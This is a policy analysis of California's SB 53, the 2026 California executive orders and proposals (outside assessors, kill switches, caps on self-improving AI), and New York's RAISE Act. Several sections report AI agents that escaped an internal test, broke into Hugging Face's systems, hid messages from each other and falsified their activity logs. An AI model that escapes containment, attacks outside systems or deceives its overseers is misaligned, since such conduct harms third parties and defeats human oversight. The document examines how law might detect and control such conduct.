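| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
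| Stolen or altered model weights | Reportable without injury | Reportable only after death or bodily injury |
| Internal risk assessments | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with annual advice |
| Deaths or injuries in a catastrophe | 100 | More than 50 |

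Only the last change made the law stricter. The loss of audits mattered most because it left the state without a regular way to check whether companies follow their frameworks. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that enforcement would depend on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

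Encode said Newsom's office helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocates and academics had joined the discussions. Wiener's staff would not say who had asked for which change, so outsiders can't tell whether Newsom insisted on removing the audits or accepted a deal that others had made.

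### What Newsom asked for at signing

Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, requested no immediate changes. He presented the law as a way to fill the gap left by Congress and press Washington for national standards. If the federal government adopted standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill," he wanted the legislature to align state law with them so companies would not face duplicate or conflicting rules.

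SB 53 already lets developers follow federal standards instead of California's for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services can approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version, and breaking the federal rule becomes a violation of SB 53. OpenAI had asked Newsom to go further and have the state treat any company that met federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules, the San Francisco Public Press reported.

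Under Newsom's condition, a weak federal standard would give the legislature no reason to relax the law, but his message cannot stop Congress from overriding SB 53.

Newsom was frank about the law's limits. ARI quotes him as saying that it "does a little, not enough."

### Complaints that OpenAI broke its own rules

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards the company's safety framework required. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating triggered extra protections against a model that deceives its developer or hides its abilities.

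OpenAI replied that the extra protections applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability. Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, did not think the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

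The Midas Project made a broader complaint in September. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53. The document covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. It describes three tiers of increasing capability for each risk except manipulation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

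OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explained how its practices fit legal requirements.

That is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, because OpenAI rated Astra "critical" under the older framework, which gave the public much the same information as a top-tier rating under the new one. The answer is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. SB 53 requires a company to summarize the assessments it carries out under its framework. If OpenAI assessed loss of control under the new framework, it should have summarized the results at release. If it did not assess that risk, it may have failed to follow the framework.

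OpenAI could defend itself by citing its framework, in which it promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. A court would have to decide whether this wording lets the company skip the assessment. If it does, companies can avoid liability by writing vague frameworks, since the statute does not specify how detailed a framework must be.

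### Why the summer's incidents were not reportable

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had reached the internet without permission and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services confirmed at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

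The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts. An event needs to satisfy only one of them.

The definition covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, if someone dies or is injured. The agents broke into another company's systems, but nobody reported an injury.

**Catastrophic harm.** The law covers conduct such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. But the harm must come from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The known effects of the attack were far below those thresholds.

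**Loss of control.** OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents, but this part also requires death or bodily injury.

**Deception of the developer** is the only part that requires no actual harm, and the OpenAI incident came closest to meeting it. A model must use deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. Mission Local reported that outside investigators found the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability, so that exception probably did not apply. The deception must also demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk," and the state's conclusion most likely rests on this condition. Agents able to hide an attack from their developer arguably do show such an increase, but the statute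 gives no way to measure it.

The developer makes this judgment first, when it decides whether to file a report. A company that reads the condition narrowly can choose not to file, and the state may never learn that there was anything to dispute.

The Office of Emergency Services defended the law, telling Mission Local that it was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair point about ordinary breaches, such as a stolen customer list, but it is less convincing for an attack carried out by the company's own models, since SB 53's findings list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among legislators' concerns.

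Because the law required no report, the public depended on what OpenAI chose to reveal. The company let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

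Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Newsom's spokeswoman replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." But the statute's annual review covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers. Nobody is required to revisit the definition of a critical safety incident, which did not cover the attack.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

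On August 21, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to amend SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

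OpenAI proposed to define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it requires no injury or billion-dollar loss. It would not cover a model that deceived its developer without affecting anyone else's systems, or one that disabled an outside service without exposing confidential data. OpenAI's definition would therefore work best as an addition to the existing four parts.

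### What the attorney general did

Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability program before the Hugging Face attack, as Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February. After the attack he opened an investigation, and in the autumn he revealed that he had subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

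Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices and alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also accused it of building agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*).

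The suit was a response to the attack, not to the Midas Project's complaint about missing risk assessments. Although the reporting duty is narrow, Bonta could still sue because consumer-protection law also covers misleading statements. But he acted after OpenAI had disclosed the attack. Consumer law lets the state punish a company for an incident the state already knows about, while a reporting duty is meant to ensure that the state learns about other incidents.

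### What the law still needs

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examined how California should put SB 53 into practice. Cuéllar, one of the three experts Newsom had appointed in 2024, was a co-author, so some sympathy for the law was to be expected. The report called SB 53 a "critical first step" and argued that the law's main value lies in producing evidence for later policy.

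The paper nevertheless concluded that California must make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents. It also called for more capacity to evaluate models and check companies' claims, and for a response to AI systems that might automate AI research. More than a year after Newsom signed the law, several basic choices remained open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

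How much evidence SB 53 produces will depend on what companies disclose and who reviews it. Outsiders can check whether a company kept its promises, as the Midas Project tried to do, only if the company publishes both a detailed framework and the results. Officials also need staff who can interpret what they receive, and the legislature's analysts expected the Office of Emergency Services to need perhaps a few million dollars a year for the work.

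The first official evidence is due from January 1, 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin reporting on incidents and the attorney general on whistleblower disclosures. The incident report may be short because SB 53 did not require developers to report the best-known incidents of 2026.

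## California's 2026 orders: outside testing, shutdown powers and limits on self-improving AI

SB 53 left California with no regular way to check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws meant to build a supply of qualified outside assessors. Later that month he ordered state agencies to study whether developers should have to use them, and in November his administration recommended that they should. It also proposed emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI that improves itself. Some of these measures were in a bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier, and others go further than anything in that bill.

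### Two laws on outside assessors

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for certifying independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that examine AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. As Newsom described it in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the system certifies those with enough technical expertise to review a model objectively. Before any organization can apply, the state's Government Operations Agency must write and publish the application requirements, procedures and criteria.

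AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors, who check whether AI models and systems comply with state law. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). An auditor might check whether a developer published the risk assessments that SB 53 requires, while a verification organization might test whether a model can help someone design a dangerous virus, even if no law forbids training such a model.

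Neither law requires developers to hire an assessor, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) noted. The laws are still useful groundwork, because such a requirement would achieve little if anyone could claim to be an assessor. Some developers will also hire assessors voluntarily, since Anthropic and OpenAI both say they will commit to outside monitoring. But a company that volunteers can choose its assessor, restrict what the assessor sees and end the arrangement when it likes. METR and Redwood Research worked under similar limits when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

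### Why Newsom changed course

In his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom worried that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement." By September 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and attacked outside companies. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans," and former colleagues quickly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in AI development and for outside monitoring, and several other industry leaders had endorsed his call. Lost Coast Outpost attributed Newsom's change of position to growing public alarm.

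The attacks gave Newsom evidence he had said was missing in 2024. His executive order cites AI agents that hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. The industry's new position also made it politically easier to act. Signing SB 1047 in 2024 would have meant overriding objections from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but in 2026 some of the companies were asking for stricter rules.

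Evidence and politics do not fully explain Newsom's change of position. He had also faulted SB 1047 for ignoring how people use a model, but the measures he asked about in 2026 ignore it too. A large developer would need a shutdown mechanism or a team of outside assessors whatever its customers did with the product. Newsom now seems to agree with the bill's supporters that a general-purpose model needs safeguards before anyone knows how people will use it.

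### The September order

Part of the order Newsom signed on September 18 sets dates for carrying out the two new laws. The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and set up the register of auditors by December 1, 2027. Newsom could set these dates without the legislature because it had already given the agency both jobs. Even on this faster schedule, no organization can apply for certification until the agency publishes its criteria. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits from 2026.

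The rest of the order asks for advice. It gave the agency until November 16, 2026, to consult the Office of Emergency Services and national experts, and to report on whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

- Large frontier developers would have to host verification organizations in their labs for periodic audits and evaluations.
- Verification organizations would check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already produce.
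- Frontier models would need a "kill switch," and a verification organization would keep testing whether it worked.
- Developers would have to report a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the kind that SB 53 had missed that summer.

Only a new statute, not the order, could impose any of these duties on a company. The order also did not commit Newsom to supporting them. The day before he signed it, he told Politico that he might call a special session of the legislature on AI, and the November deadline left time for one.

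On September 23, Newsom named four experts to advise the agency. Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office under President Biden, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, had advised the federal AI Safety Institute. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University studies how to design legal and regulatory systems for AI. Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter, was the first White House chief digital officer. They had less than eight weeks to assess a list of specific measures. The experts Newsom appointed in 2024 had taken almost nine months to set out general principles.

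### What the November report recommended

The agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Newsom presented it in Washington and asked Congress and President Trump to adopt its framework or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

#### Minimum standards and outside testing

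Under SB 53, each company writes its own safety rules and can comply by promising little. The agency proposed that the state set minimum standards that all AI companies must meet. These would cover safety, security and transparency and refer to national and international standards, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

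Applying the standards to all companies addresses Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 would have missed small but dangerous models. But a startup with ten employees cannot do the same paperwork as OpenAI, a problem that SB 1047 avoided. Legislators would have to decide which standards apply to everyone and which depend on a model's size or abilities.

Companies would also have to submit their models to independent testing during training, development and deployment, even without officials first suspecting a danger. Testing before release matters because models can already cause harm at that stage, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

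The state would license the verification organizations and could revoke the license of one that lost its independence or technical expertise. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The agency suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations itself. An assessor could then report a serious flaw without worrying about losing the company's next contract. The assessor would still depend on the company for access to the model, so the law would have to guarantee that access too.

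The agency also proposed a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service that would give more people access to the computing power needed for AI. SB 1047 had called for a plan for CalCompute, but only if the legislature provided the money, according to the bill's text. A surcharge would avoid relying on the state budget, but it would make every test more expensive, which would encourage companies to buy only the testing the law required.

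#### Incident reports

The agency recommended that developers report more kinds of incidents and do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The developer would still be the first to judge whether an event was reportable, so a precise definition of a reportable incident matters at least as much as a short deadline. The law would also need to specify when the 48 hours begin. OpenAI noticed irregularities in May 2026 but disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. A 48-hour limit would not have shortened that delay if the company could argue that it had not yet discovered an incident.

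The report also recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who could alert the state to incidents that a company had decided not to report.

#### Emergency shutdown

Developers of large AI systems would have to show that they can shut down their models, and outsiders would verify their plans for containing a dangerous model. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost, officials would use this power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

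SB 1047 also required a shutdown capability, but it did not let an official order a company to use it. The attorney general would have had to ask a judge for an injunction. Under the new proposal, a company would have to obey the state first and could challenge the order in court afterward. California courts can already set aside an agency's order if the agency exceeded its legal powers or lacked enough evidence, but an ordinary case could keep a company's main product offline for months. Legislators would need to set a deadline for a hearing and specify how much evidence the state must show.

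They would also need to define an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk officers, objected that a law can grant a shutdown power in one sentence without establishing what evidence justifies its use or whether anyone has tested the procedure. If a hospital reported an intrusion by an AI agent and the developer replied that the agent was somebody else's, an official would have to decide within hours, while the developer held most of the evidence. Requiring developers to preserve activity logs and show them to the state on request would help more than broadening the definition of an emergency.

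A state with a well-designed shutdown power can order a developer to turn off the model copies it runs, but it still cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

#### Limits on self-improving AI

Recursive self-improvement means an AI model designing its own successor without human help. If the successor is better at AI research, it can design the next model faster, and so on. The worry is that people would be unable to follow or correct the process.

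Some AI company employees share this concern. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to the think tank IFP. They argued that their companies were close to fully automating this research.

The agency recommended requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and giving the state power to cap both the development and the use of self-improving AI. In practice, disclosure would have to come first, because officials cannot choose a sensible cap without knowing how much of this work companies already do.

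A cap is harder to write than a reporting duty. Computing power can be measured, but a law would also have to define when AI's help with research becomes self-improvement, and engineers already use AI to write code, check results and plan experiments. If the definition covered only research with no human involvement, a company could avoid the cap by having an employee approve each step without really reviewing it. Covering every use of AI in research would restrict work that makes models safer.

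The employees also asked for pacing through international coordination, because a limit on one group of companies could let another pull ahead. California cannot provide that coordination. It can limit the companies under its jurisdiction, which include several of the leaders, but not their competitors in China.

### How the proposals compare with SB 1047

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | November 2026 proposals |
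|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Each developer writes and follows its own protocol, and takes reasonable care | The state sets minimum standards |
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Minimum standards for all AI companies |
| Outside checks | Annual audit by a firm the developer hires | Testing throughout a model's life, perhaps by assessors the state assigns |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 48 hours |
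| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it; a court could order it | Developer must show it can do it; the state could order it in an emergency |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Depends on the standards the state sets |
| Self-improving AI | No specific limit | Disclosure of computing power, and a power to cap |

On most of these subjects, Newsom's administration proposed more than SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. The largest change is that the November proposals would have the state set the standards and let it intervene directly, whereas SB 1047 relied on developers to judge their own models and on the attorney general and the courts to correct them.

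### Objections and replies

A developer could argue that the First Amendment limits what the state can make it disclose. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. The argument is weaker against a duty to report test results or computing power, because these are facts about a product rather than opinions on a controversial subject. It is weaker still if the report goes confidentially to a state office. A shutdown order raises a harder First Amendment question because it would cut off everyone who uses the model to write or find information. The state's case would be strongest if it were responding to something the model had done, such as breaking into a network.

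Developers could also object that an emergency order violates due process by shutting down a valuable product before they get a hearing. The Constitution normally requires the hearing first, but courts have long made an exception for urgent dangers. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous mining immediately, partly because mine operators could get a prompt hearing afterward. A California law that also provided a prompt hearing would have a good chance of surviving this objection.

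The state's lack of expertise is a more serious problem. OpenAI argued in 2024 that federal agencies were better placed to handle weapons risks, and some of the relevant information is classified. Microsoft called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), partly because governments have expertise and sensitive data that others lack. California's plan relies on licensed assessors instead, which reduces the number of specialists the state must employ. But officials who cannot evaluate a model may also struggle to tell a good assessor from a bad one, and they must still decide for themselves whether to order a shutdown. The state would need at least a small technical staff of its own.

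Opponents of SB 1047 warned that companies would leave California, and the new proposals raise the same concern. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state. As with SB 1047, moving would not free a company from rules on the products it offers Californians. The threat to leave is more believable for the cap on self-improvement, because a developer can do that research entirely inside the company. It might move the work to another state and argue that California has no authority over it. But moving researchers and a headquarters is costly, and a company would gain nothing by moving if other states or Congress adopted the same limit.

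Some of the public criticism of the measures may concern Newsom himself, who is widely expected to run for president in 2028. He announced the recommendations in Washington and used them to attack Trump for leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. His ambitions are a reason to examine whether the proposals would work, though not to think them wrong, since a candidate benefits from announcing a kill switch even if no one can use it. Ambition alone does not explain his positions on AI regulation, because he was also a likely candidate when he vetoed SB 1047.

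Industry has so far responded more warmly than it did in 2024. Tino Cuéllar, one of the three experts Newsom appointed that year and now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. He supported the general direction but did not endorse a particular bill, and companies may object once they see the exact limits and penalties.

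### The bills and the next governor

On December 1, Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week. It would promote newly drafted AI safety bills and let agencies begin administrative work before the bills passed, so they could "hit the ground running," according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the November report. Agencies could use the time to plan, consult experts and draft forms.

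On December 7, the day the new legislature met, Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit the computing power that developers can use for recursive self-improvement. White reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide computing power between safety research and making AI more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The Office of Emergency Services could restrict the deployment of frontier models and make companies do more research on the risks.

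The bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can use for self-improvement, and the emergency services office would adjust the limit every three months, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Frequent adjustments suit a field that changes quickly, but the bill would give a disaster-response office a technical decision that could cost companies billions of dollars. The office would need independently verified figures from the companies to decide well, and the state will not publish its criteria for verification organizations until the spring.

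Other proposals are stricter than the November report. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) describes one opening-day bill that would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control and another that would place state evaluators inside large labs. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a proposed temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which is stricter than a cap because it would stop the work altogether. Bonta is also backing bills to expand SB 53's reporting rules, address developers' liability and ban the sale of sensitive personal data for AI training.

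Newsom's successor will almost certainly be the one to sign or veto these bills. California's constitution bars legislators from acting on an ordinary bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of a house votes to waive the wait. For bills introduced on December 7, that day is January 7, and Newsom's term ends on January 4. A special session could have moved faster.

The decision therefore passes to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, also a Democrat. In a written statement, Becerra promised early legislation on incident reporting and emergency shutdowns, Lost Coast Outpost reported. The promise did not cover a cap on self-improvement, the most novel proposal and probably the hardest to enforce. He will also inherit Newsom's executive orders, which stay in force unless he changes them. He could postpone the 2027 dates in the September order where the statutes allow,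 but not cancel the certification system or the register of auditors, because the legislature created both by law.

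## New York and Illinois: a law rewritten at signing and a law requiring audits

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025 that was stricter than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with SB 53's text. Illinois legislators based their bill on the California and New York laws and added a requirement for an annual outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed it unchanged.

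### The bill New York's legislature passed

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Senate passed it almost unanimously on June 12, 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

The New York State Senate's first draft of the bill, from March 2025, required an annual outside audit and protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers. It set penalties as a percentage of the cost of the computing power a company used for training. By June, legislators had already dropped the audit and the whistleblower section and replaced the percentages with fixed sums.

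The bill New York's legislature passed was still close to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. Before releasing a model, the company had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and put "appropriate safeguards" in place. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could request a copy of the protocol with almost no redactions.

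The bill also barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed the equivalent of a serious crime with no meaningful human involvement. "Deploy" covered a company's own use of a model as well as its release, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

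Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. An event that hurt nobody could count if it gave "demonstrable evidence" that critical harm had become more likely. The bill's examples included the theft or escape of model weights, a model acting without a user's request, and the critical failure of a safety control. The attorney general could seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

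### How Hochul had it rewritten

The bill did not reach Hochul until December. A New York governor has 10 days after receiving a bill, not counting Sundays, to sign it, veto it or agree on chapter amendments, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The wait helped her because California had enacted SB 53 in the meantime, and she could offer that law as an alternative.

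Hochul's proposal replaced the entire RAISE Act with California's SB 53, almost word for word. Lapowsky broke the story in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, citing two people who had seen the draft. One of them described the governor's message as "Take it or leave it." According to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), legislative leaders would not accept a copy of California's law, and three people who knew about the talks expected a veto if Hochul did not compromise.

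It is hard to know whether Hochul would have carried out her threat. The sources were anonymous, people in a negotiation have reasons to make the other side look stubborn, and she later gave ground on several points. But legislators had to take the threat seriously because they had never overridden one of her vetoes, even though they had passed this bill by a large enough margin to do so.

People on both sides of the bill were raising or spending political money. Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. The advertisement called the RAISE Act part of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules." One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the committee had frightened Hochul, who faced reelection in 2026. The American Prospect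 reported that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for her. Bores had held one too, which raised $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations do not affect her decisions, and no public evidence proves otherwise.

Hochul explained the changes in her signing memo by saying that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That was a fair criticism of the release bar, which had the same weakness as the one in SB 1047. It doesn't explain the other changes, because the original $10 million penalty and $100 million spending threshold were as specific as the $1 million penalty and revenue test that replaced them.

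Tech:NYC's chief executive, Julie Samuels, made a different argument for the rewrite, telling City & State that if New York adopted a framework similar to California's, the two states would have "just created a national standard." The sponsors feared that outcome because they wanted SB 53 to be a minimum for other states to build on, and a second large state with identical rules would have made it look like the agreed maximum.

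Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed it a week after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. The Assembly passed the chapter amendment on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amendment moved the start date to January 1, 2027. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, so the stricter version seems to have been in force for eight days in March.

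### What the final law kept and lost

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeals the text the legislature had passed and replaces it.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training computation | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Smaller models copied from frontier models | Count as frontier models if they cost over $5 million to train | No separate rule |
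| Dangerous models | No release or ordinary use if the risk is unreasonable | No bar |
| Deaths or injuries in a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Reportable incidents | Evidence of increased risk is enough | California's four kinds |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
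| Injunctions | Attorney general may seek one | Not mentioned |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of the office's costs |
| Start | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 |

Removing the bar on release weakened the bill most. Under the final law, a company can release a model that fails its tests unless the company's own safety framework forbids it.

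Because of the change from spending to revenue, companies that have built a powerful model with investors' money but do not yet sell much have only the lighter duties, as they do under SB 53.

The final law also dropped a clause on distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar abilities. The clause was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, and one of Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook." The June text does not fully support this complaint. A distilled model that cost $6 million would have counted as a frontier model, but its maker would have had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A company that trained its models cheaply enough would have had no duties under either version.

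The new definition of an incident may matter more than any of these changes. New York adopted California's four categories, which had left OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face outside SB 53. The June text would have fit that event much better, since AI agents that break out of a test and attack another company are good evidence that a safety control has failed. It would also have been in force by then. OpenAI could have argued that the law applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which may not have been true of a model in an internal test. New York would still have had a serious case for demanding a report, which it would not have under the final law.

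### What the sponsors won back

Legislators won stricter terms than Hochul first proposed. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that she had proposed California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and only when an incident had definitely happened. The final law requires companies to report within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by keeping an internal investigation open. Hochul had also wanted to cap all penalties at $1 million, but the sponsors got the maximum raised to $3 million for repeat violations.

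Two wording changes in New York's law could prove important. California's SB 53 requires each company to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as testing and cybersecurity, while New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company could satisfy California's law by stating that it takes outside testing seriously, but New York's attorney general could argue that the same statement breaks the law because it does not specify who tests what, or when.

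The sponsors also won a new regulatory office, in a department that already supervises the cybersecurity of banks and other financial companies. Large developers must register with the office, name their major owners and a contact person, and pay a proportionate share of its costs. The office must publish a list of registered companies. California has no such list, so outsiders have had to guess which companies its law covers. From 2028, the New York office must also report every year on incidents and recommend changes to the law.

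The office can also write rules. The act lets it consider additional reporting and publication requirements that would make AI safer or more transparent, whereas most such changes in California need a new statute. The limits of this power are uncertain. The office can clearly require companies to submit their frameworks, because the act gives that as an example, but it almost certainly could not use a rule to bring back the bar on release.

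Gounardes told City & State that New York had "passed now the strongest law in the country." The final law was the strongest at the time on deadlines, repeat penalties and the regulator's powers, but unlike SB 53, it has no whistleblower section. Bores made a more modest claim, saying the deal had shown that SB 53 was "merely a first step."

Industry got most of what it had asked for. It failed to get the 15-day deadline but had more success limiting which events companies must report, according to lawyers writing in the New York Law Journal (2025). One of Lapowsky's sources had said that signing Hochul's first draft would be little different from vetoing the bill, because the same companies already owed the same duties to California. That would have been nearly true of the draft, but the final law gives New York a regulator with its own staff, money and rulemaking power.

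### How New York has prepared

The state spent the months before the law took effect setting up the office. Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee on September 21, 2026, and said New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch," according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Newsom had ordered a study of the idea three days earlier. Hochul would probably need the legislature to pass a kill switch requirement, because it has little to do with reporting or publication.

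Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the office opened its portal on November 10 and that large developers have until January 1 to register. A large developer that operates a frontier model in New York without registering can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. That is trivial for such a company, but refusing to register would be a public act of defiance and invite closer attention from the attorney general.

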